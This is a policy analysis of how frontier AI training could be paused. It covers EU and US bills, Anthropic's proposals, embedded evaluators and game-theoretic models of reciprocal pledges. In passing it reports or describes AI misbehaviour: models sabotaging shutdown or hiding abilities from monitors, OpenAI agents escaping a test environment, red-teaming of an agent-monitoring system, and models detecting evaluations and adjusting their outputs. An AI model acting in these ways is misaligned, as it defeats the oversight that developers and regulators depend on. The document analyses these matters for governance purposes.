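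### What the laws in force allow

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a process for ordering a pause. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a serious systemic risk, and might argue that these include halting further training. The Act does not list that power, and a developer would contest the argument.

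The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. To stop a training run inside the United States, federal officials would have to rely on a broad reading of export controls or a general emergency statute, and courts might reject that reading.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before releasing them. Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department would also send Congress detailed recommendations each year for overseeing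 advanced AI, which could lead to a stricter system. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee responsible for the bill, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her support might get the bill a hearing, but that industry opposition might still stop it.

That bill would delay release but leave training alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also mostly leave training alone. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate response after a "covered incident", such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The listed responses are to stop running the model, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. The list doesn't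 include stopping training, but it isn't exhaustive.

An order would have no expiry date. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court.

The bill has two gaps that matter for a pause. It applies to companies that make a model available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it seems not to cover a more dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July, and lawyers could argue for months over whether that exclusion applies. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, which may be why it doesn't resolve the question.

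The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, is the clearest example of a bill that would give an official the power to pause a particular developer's training. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident that involves weapons, certain unsupervised conduct or a model evading control.

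The process has several steps:

1. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, each hire a licensed outside assessor. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days.
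3. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days. Renewing it takes a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A provisional order followed by a final one would last at most 135 days unless renewed. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, which the June letter to Anthropic did not do.

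The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like an attempt to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, but it might not succeed, because a future Secretary could cite diversion risks, as Lutnick did.

Another weakness is that the responsible official could raise the bill's compute threshold, currently 10²⁶ operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would spare smaller companies as training runs grow, but the official would need to lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

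A more basic problem with emergency orders is that they stop one developer while its rivals carry on, the same situation that made Anthropic give up its own pause commitment. A general rule, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill, avoids this problem, at least within one country. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for an even broader prohibition, but doesn't specify who would impose it, who would check compliance or what the penalty for a violation would be.

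### Amodei's five principles

In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a model, under rules modeled on aviation regulation. Tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three risks. He thought stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon, but warned against adopting them prematurely. By 30 November he wanted the government to be able to block training as well.

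Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles in the new essay:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test every frontier model. The government can block releases, internal use and training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
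- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The last principle comes closest to a pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as a set of capability thresholds beyond which a developer could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security. This would turn a risk-triggered pledge into law. It would bind every company at or near the frontier, so no developer could use a careless domestic rival as an excuse.

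The newest idea, the speed limit, would require a developer to wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Training could continue during the wait, and older models could keep helping with it. The wait would slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Even if training took no time, a developer could complete only about four to six rounds of that loop a year.

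Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait for itself, which would allow 26 rounds a year. Since training a frontier model takes far longer than two weeks, the wait will not limit the loop much. Amodei says that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Still, the gap between the wait he recommends for everyone and the one his company has adopted is a fair measure of how much competition limits what a company will do alone.

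Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It did so to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. This appears to be the test in its scaling policy for a highly capable model, so the policy's promises to delay may now apply. Parekh reports that Amodei calls the new steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

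The proposals and the June order compare as follows:

| | Commerce order, June 2026 | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Developers above a compute threshold | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model they offer to others | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Companies at or near the frontier |
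| What stops | Access by foreigners; in practice, all access | Release | Running the model and access to it | Development, deployment or internal use | Release, internal use or training; for 60 to 90 days, using a new model to improve later ones |
| What triggers it | The department's view of the security risk | Crossing the threshold | A covered incident | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An unacceptable risk, a much stronger model, or capability outrunning safety |
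| What else it depends on | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, though he wants tighter export controls on China alongside |
| Who verifies it | Commerce Department | Department of Energy | Homeland Security, by audit or inspection | Commerce Department, with licensed assessors at the largest developers | Government or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators |
| What ends it | The department's withdrawal | Submitting to the tests | The Secretary or a court | Expiry after 45 or 90 days, or the risk passing | The end of the wait, or safety catching up |
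| What a breach costs | Export-control penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prosecution if wilful | For Congress to set |

Amodei's principles are an outline. The bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Stanton quotes a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, promising to make AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto whatever passes. Supporters would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If the veto stood, the administration would still have the export controls it used in June, without the deadlines and hearings in the FRONTIER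 Act.

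## Who decides, who is covered and how compliance is checked

A single company can pause faster than any legislature can act. OpenAI stopped part of its training immediately after the July hacking incident, without needing outside approval. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would let officials order a pause.

Reciprocal pledges give up most of this advantage, because the developers first have to agree on terms and build systems for checking each other. That would probably take at least as long as passing a statute. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of OpenAI's own precautions, but not of a pause that starts only when other developers join.

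Governments can also act quickly against a single company, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls in June. How quickly a pause can start therefore depends more on how many developers it has to cover than on who orders it.

### Who escapes

| | Pledge among developers | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that refuse to sign | Escape, and may release the signatories as well | Covered |
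| Open-weight developers | Covered if they sign, except for weights already published | Covered in the US, except for weights already published |
| Foreign companies | Free to sign, if their governments let them | Covered only for what they do or sell in the US |
| New entrants | Escape until they sign | Covered once they cross the law's threshold |

The main advantage of a law is that it applies to developers in the country without their consent. With a pledge, the developers least worried about safety are the least likely to sign. Developers' public support for a slowdown is a poor guide to who would sign. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, both said in September that AI development needs to slow down, but they were agreeing with an essay and did not commit to anything by doing so.

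Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, are a problem for both instruments. A pause can stop the next release but cannot recall the last one, and other people can keep building on it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading US ones. If US developers stopped for longer than that gap while Chinese developers kept up their current speed, the most capable models in the world would be free to download. (Chinese developers might slow down with no leader to learn from, so the true limit is probably somewhat longer.)

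In principle, a pledge can cover foreign companies more easily than a national mandate can. A French or Chinese developer could sign one without a treaty, whereas the US Congress cannot forbid a company in Hangzhou to train a model there. But a Chinese developer could keep its pledge only if the Chinese government allowed it to.

A law can cover new entrants more easily than a pledge can, if it uses the right threshold. A compute threshold covers a new company as soon as it plans a large enough training run. A revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in the AI Kill Switch Act, misses a well-funded young company with few customers. A pledge doesn't cover a new company until the company signs it. A pause also makes entering the field more attractive, because the leading developers are not moving further ahead. A newcomer that gets near the frontier and refuses to pause could end a reciprocal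 pause.

### The problem of China

Neither a US law nor a pledge among US companies binds Chinese developers. If a reciprocal pledge requires Chinese participation and Chinese developers don't join, it never takes effect and there is no pause. A national law takes effect even if Chinese developers don't pause, so the country that passed it gives up some of its lead.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and on what China wants. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Goldstein argues that a global pause is out of reach without China. He points out that Anthropic's June essay never mentions the country. He thinks US developers are ahead mainly because they have more computing power, and that China is determined to close that gap. He also thinks China is interested in safeguards largely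 as a way to blunt the American advantage. He may be right, but a government can sign an agreement for selfish reasons and still keep it, as happened with much of Cold War arms control.

Amodei draws on the same history. ABC News describes his ladder of possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body
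- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement

He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. The argument is much stronger for pacing than for a full pause, because the leader would lose more the longer a pause lasted.

Talks between the US and China are still at a very early stage. The US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account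 referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Nothing described in these accounts limits the training or release of models. But only governments can hold such talks, and a later agreement on pacing would need something like an incident channel, which a pledge among companies can't replace.

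### What outsiders can observe

Large-scale training needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are fairly easy to count or measure. A few companies design most AI chips, and Goldstein notes that TSMC of Taiwan dominates their manufacturing. He thinks a pause is infeasible without control over that supply chain, including physical devices that monitor where chips go. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so an inspector could compare a site's electricity use with the number of chips its owner declares.

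These measurements set an upper limit on how much training a company could be doing. They do not show how much it is doing, because the same chips also serve customers and run small experiments. To find that out, someone inside the company has to check the records of which jobs ran, how much compute each used and which staff could use which models. That person can also ask employees what they are working on.

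Algorithmic research is much harder to observe. A better training method may start as an idea and a few small experiments, and developers can also use their existing models for this research. According to Anthropic's June essay, the company regularly gives its models the code for training a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by about 3 times on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups in real training, but they show that a company could find useful improvements during a pause without starting a large training run.

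Counting chips would not help much here, and stopping such work might not be desirable. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a performance gap, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Most advocates of a pause would want safety research like this to continue, but to outside observers it looks the same as research on making models more capable.

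A stop is easier to verify than a slowdown, because an evaluator only has to check whether a large training run is taking place. To confirm that a company is going more slowly, the evaluator also needs to know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

Anthropic also treats detecting a breach as a lower standard than verifying that none has occurred. It expects even detection to be hard, because the inputs to training have many other uses.

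Many proposals for checking an international pause borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor nuclear material. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, explains the limits of this comparison. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they don't need to be as capable as what they inspect. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost adds that frontier models can detect evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their outputs.

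This objection is strong against pauses that start or end when a model reaches a certain capability, but weaker against a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips. Even the nuclear system depends on countries staying in it. Its underlying treaty lets a member leave on 90 days' notice, and North Korea did so in 2003.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact sensitive information.

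Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The arrangement has some support beyond one company, because Anthropic and others had signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

The first results came on 5 November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and AP (2026) summarised the finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The evaluators were therefore willing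 to publicly question how the company had applied its own rules, which is more than sceptics expected.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a report that helped rivals speed up their research would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

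OpenAI's arrangement spreads the work among more organisations. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September and said OpenAI would follow. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to an ordinary safety review, but it could do a lot of harm to a reciprocal pause, because rivals would be deciding from week to week whether to stay paused.

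OpenAI had let outsiders test some of its defences before that. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

Reviewers who have access still have to work out what to measure. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards. But they found the company's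 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that METR's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR did this review under older terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Fuller access should help, but probably only up to a point. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July hacking incident, wants evaluators to spend less effort on checking such claims and more on producing new evidence, and to make as much of it public as possible so that outsiders can judge how good the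 evaluators are.

These doubts matter most when a pause ends, because METR could probably tell whether Anthropic had stopped a large training run but would be far less able to tell whether it was safe to resume.

### Independence, and what a government inspector could add

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to refuse the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

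Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf also argues that an evaluator with the same skills who works alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he suspects the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

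Both critics wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms. METR's November reviews look less captured than they predicted, and METR does not look short of money, with about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. But the objection about revocable authority still applies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them.

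An inspector with legal powers could subpoena documents and sworn testimony, and a company that lied or refused would risk penalties. The company couldn't end the inspection if it disliked a report. A government could also send inspectors to every frontier developer, including those that would never have invited METR, and the inspectors could compare their findings without each company's permission. In a reciprocal pause, each developer could then rely on an inspector's finding about its rivals without seeing their secrets.

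A government body without such powers depends largely on developers' cooperation. Rost's example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release. It cannot compel a developer to give it access, require changes to a model or block a release, and companies can stop cooperating at any time.

Oversight bodies need skilled staff as well as powers. Government salaries are usually further below Anthropic's than a well-funded nonprofit's are, so Karpf's argument about pay applies at least as strongly to public inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration has some of the strongest oversight powers of any body Rost examines, but he notes that staff cuts of about 15% have raised concerns about whether it can keep up with its reviews of medical devices. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter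 alongside access. The most promising arrangement is probably for specialists like METR to do the technical work while a government guarantees their access and punishes obstruction. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act come close to this.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf's deeper objection would apply even if compliance could be verified perfectly. He accepts that Amodei is genuinely concerned about AI but argues that he puts commercial ambition first, since he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The regulation Amodei asks for tends to require everyone to do what Anthropic already does, and Anthropic can revise its own promises when they get in the way. Karpf would rather see governments use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies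 liable for harm.

The complaint about self-interest is weaker than it was in September, because in November Amodei asked for a government power to block training, which could be used against Anthropic as easily as against OpenAI. But most of the argument does not depend on his motives, because the people who bear the risk did not choose the chief executive and cannot remove him, however sincere he is.

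Rost turns this complaint into a systematic comparison. He rates six kinds of AI governance on six requirements drawn from political theory, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers come out worst, failing on four:

- legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept
- accountability, which requires someone who can demand explanations and impose consequences
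- non-domination, which requires that those affected can contest decisions
- resilience, which requires that the system survive the failure of one part

On legitimacy, Rost's complaint is that the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results.

One person made these ratings, using a framework he also designed, and he asks others to repeat the exercise. The ratings cover safety frameworks and promises made to governments, not reciprocal pause pledges. Rost describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability, which was no longer quite true once METR became involved. But METR cannot require Anthropic to justify a decision or punish it for a bad one.

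The legitimacy argument is also weaker against pausing than against continuing. A company can stop making a product without a democratic mandate, but it needs a better justification to impose a risk on people who had no say, or to agree with its rivals on how fast the whole industry may go and when everyone may resume.

Legislation does not guarantee legitimacy either. Rost rates the EU's AI Act as only "strained" on legitimacy, even though an elected parliament passed it, partly because unelected standards bodies decide much of what it means in practice. The June export controls were also a government decision, made by one department alone.

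### The case against government pauses

Critics of government pauses worry that a temporary measure could become permanent. An official who lifts a pause will get the blame if something goes wrong, while few people will notice the benefits lost by keeping it. Whether to lift the pause could also become a partisan fight with little connection to the state of safety research. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is at risk of becoming permanent because it lasts until a new agency has working rules, which can take years.

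Legislators can reduce the danger that a mandated pause becomes too hard to end by setting an expiry date, as in the FRONTIER Act, but developers then need only wait for that date. Industry pauses may instead end too soon, before anyone has learned anything from them, because any participant can end one by resuming work.

Officials could abuse the power to stop AI research by using it against companies they dislike or by exempting their own military projects. The risk grows with the length and reach of the pause. Enforcing a worldwide pause for decades could require an authority that monitors most of the world's computing, which a tyrannical government could use to control people. A 90-day wait before using a new model for research would not require such an authority. An industry pause is safer in this respect because companies cannot imprison anyone, though large developers might still write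 its terms to keep smaller ones out. It also leaves a handful of companies in control of a very powerful technology, which is the form of domination that worries Rost.

If careful developers stop, researchers and investment may move to less careful ones, and much of the remaining work may take place where safety rules are looser. Opponents usually raise this displacement as an objection to national laws, but it is a stronger objection to pledges. A researcher who wants to keep working at the frontier would have to find an employer abroad under a national law, but could stay in the US under a pledge that some US companies refuse to sign.

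A pause can also hold back the safety research it is meant to make time for. Safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and if no stronger ones appear, they may spend the time on problems that later models don't have. This applies equally to pledged and mandated pauses. It matters less if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models, but it suggests that extending a pause would bring less benefit after a year or two.

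Finally, a pause may be followed by a jump in progress, known as compute overhang. Better chips would contribute little to this jump after a short pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy only about 15% more after a six-month pause, but 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. The number of chips is growing much faster. Goldstein estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, a rate that would double it in six months. Companies would have reason to keep buying chips during a pause on training, because they would still have customers to serve. They would also have months of new research ideas to try when the pause ended.

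The jump would follow either an industry pause or a legal one, but a law has more ways to soften it. It could limit data centre construction during the pause, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps afterwards. Companies could agree on similar steps, but each would have a reason to skip one as soon as it suspected that a rival had. Pacing avoids most of this problem because developers that never stop training have less of a backlog to release. This is perhaps the best argument for slowing development rather than pausing it.

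## Why a company would promise to pause only if its rivals do

Suppose two frontier developers must each decide whether to race or pause. Each outcome has a score for how good it is for a company, counting both its profits and the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone. Each company scores 2 if both race and 3 if both pause. If only one races, it takes the lead and scores 4, while the company that paused scores 0.

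| The company's score | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | 2 | 4 |
| Company pauses | 0 | 3 |

Racing is better for the company whatever its rival does. The company scores 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, and 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI labs' situation in the summer of 2026.

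A reciprocal pledge rules out the outcome in which a company pauses while its rival openly races, but either company may still be tempted to cheat. If one trains in secret after both have pledged, the other finds out with probability q and resumes training, which returns both to a payoff of 2. If the cheating goes undetected, the cheater gets 4. Cheating therefore yields 2q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 2q, on average, while honesty yields 3, so honesty is the better choice when q is more than one half.

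That is a fairly low bar for the evaluators, but it assumes that they catch a cheat at once. If the cheat gets 4 for a fraction d of the pause before it is caught, cheating yields 4 − 2q(1 − d). When detection takes a quarter of the pause, q has to exceed two thirds. When it takes half, cheating and honesty are equally good even if detection is certain. The calculation also assumes that a cheat loses its advantage on discovery, but a company that has secretly trained a better model still has it after being caught. This is why Anthropic calls the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous.

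The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, objects that nobody could enforce a pause on a large country even if cheating could be reliably detected. A conditional pledge can be enforced without a global authority, because the penalty for cheating is only that the others start racing again. But that penalty is weak if the cheat is already far ahead, and it also hurts the honest companies.

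### When trust is the only obstacle

The game changes if a lone racer scores 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a system that nobody can control is dangerous even to the company that built it first. A company then does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause, but it still races if it expects its rival to race. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and only mistrust keeps the companies racing. This game is called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

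Pausing can still require a lot of trust. If the company thinks its rival will pause with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from pausing and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Pausing is better only when p is above 0.8. In the original game, pausing would not have been better at any value of p.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Repetition also helps because companies that expect to deal with each other again can reward cooperation and retaliate against cheating.

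Researchers disagree about which game the real race resembles. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states racing to superintelligence are in a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that both sides would be much better off cooperating. Verification that is far from perfect could then be enough, and it might mainly serve to create some initial trust. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that each side mainly wants to be ahead. Under that assumption, being overtaken is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a later one, so a side that slows down loses regardless of what the other does. The two papers differ on what the players want and how much danger they see in winning. A company might change its rivals' minds about the danger by publishing convincing evidence of it.

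Some companies may not be in either game. In the stage game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers score 2 each per round and two safe ones only 1, so there is no dilemma until the risk of disaster is counted. Over a whole game, two developers who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Safety is better for both only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. A chief executive with these payoffs who thinks the risk is lower has no reason to want a joint pause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta may see the race this way. He has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

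### Two models of the race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government help. Each company can change how fast it develops capabilities at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

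The companies race when risk is low, but when it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Between these levels, both racing and pacing are stable, and a company cannot move from one to the other by itself. In one numerical example, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.340 by slowing down for a while and 0.345 by racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

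Companies keep pacing in this intermediate range because of the threat that any breach will start a race that never ends. The threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model internally and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it. If the delay is too long, pacing can't be sustained at intermediate risk. This is a good argument for letting evaluators see internal models as well as released ones.

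Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

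The mechanism is more informative than the totals. Each lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than some minimum, which Gan calls a hurdle. For a racing lab the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Labs acting together would accept the delay at 0.25%, since some lab wins the prize however slowly they all go.

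About 7.5 percentage points of the racing hurdle come from the contest for the prize, and only half a point comes from labs ignoring the danger they create for one another. Gan admits that the choice of inputs largely determines this split, but the split suggests that a company could take the risk seriously and still race. More competitors make the problem worse by raising the hurdle, from 5.0% with two labs to 10.6% with four.

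Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to move at a common speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that each lab picks one level of research effort and keeps to it, so no lab can respond when another cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows responses but has only two companies. For a reciprocal pledge to hold among six or seven developers, they would need to monitor each other about as well as those two companies do.

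### How little the promise can cost

Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion, and the company promises to pause only if all seven of its rivals do. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of pausing, the chance that all seven pause is 0.5⁷, or 1 in 128. The expected cost of the promise is then $10 billion divided by 128, or about $78 million. If each rival instead has a 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all seven pause is about 48%, and the expected cost is about $4.8 billion.

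Independence here means that knowing one rival's decision doesn't help predict another's. This is unrealistic, because a frightening incident or government pressure would push all of them the same way. If all seven always made the same choice, a 50% chance that each would pause would also be a 50% chance that all would, and the promise would cost $5 billion. The decisions could also diverge, for example if one rival saw every other company's pause as its chance to get ahead. The condition might then never be met, and the promise would cost nothing.

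Anthropic's pledge also applies only if systems for verifying a pause exist, which lowers the expected cost of the promise further. If there were a one-in-five chance of such systems existing, the $78 million would fall to about $16 million.

A company that makes this promise gets good publicity immediately, whether or not its rivals ever pause. A developer that privately hopes never to pause therefore has almost as much reason to make the promise as one that badly wants a pause. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere. If all sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would make the promise, hearing it should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%.

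This is the strongest argument for calling reciprocal pledges rhetoric that requires no sacrifice. It is weaker against a company that works to bring about the condition it set. A developer that helps build verification systems or recruits other companies makes it more likely that it will have to pause, which an insincere developer would avoid.

### Pledges that bind once enough people sign

A threshold pledge binds nobody until a stated number of others have signed. In the two-company game, signing one is safe because both companies pause and score 3 instead of 2 if the rival also signs, and if it doesn't, both race and score 2, as they would have anyway. This solves the problem of trust, but each company is again tempted to cheat once the pledge takes effect.

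Anthropic's reciprocal pledge is close to a threshold pledge that takes effect only if every company near the frontier joins. A pledge with a lower threshold would be far more likely to take effect. If seven rivals each join independently with probability 0.5, the chance that at least five join is 23%, compared with less than 1% for all seven. If the probability is 0.9 each, those chances are 97% and 48%. But with a threshold of five, up to two companies could keep racing, and every company would like to be one of them.

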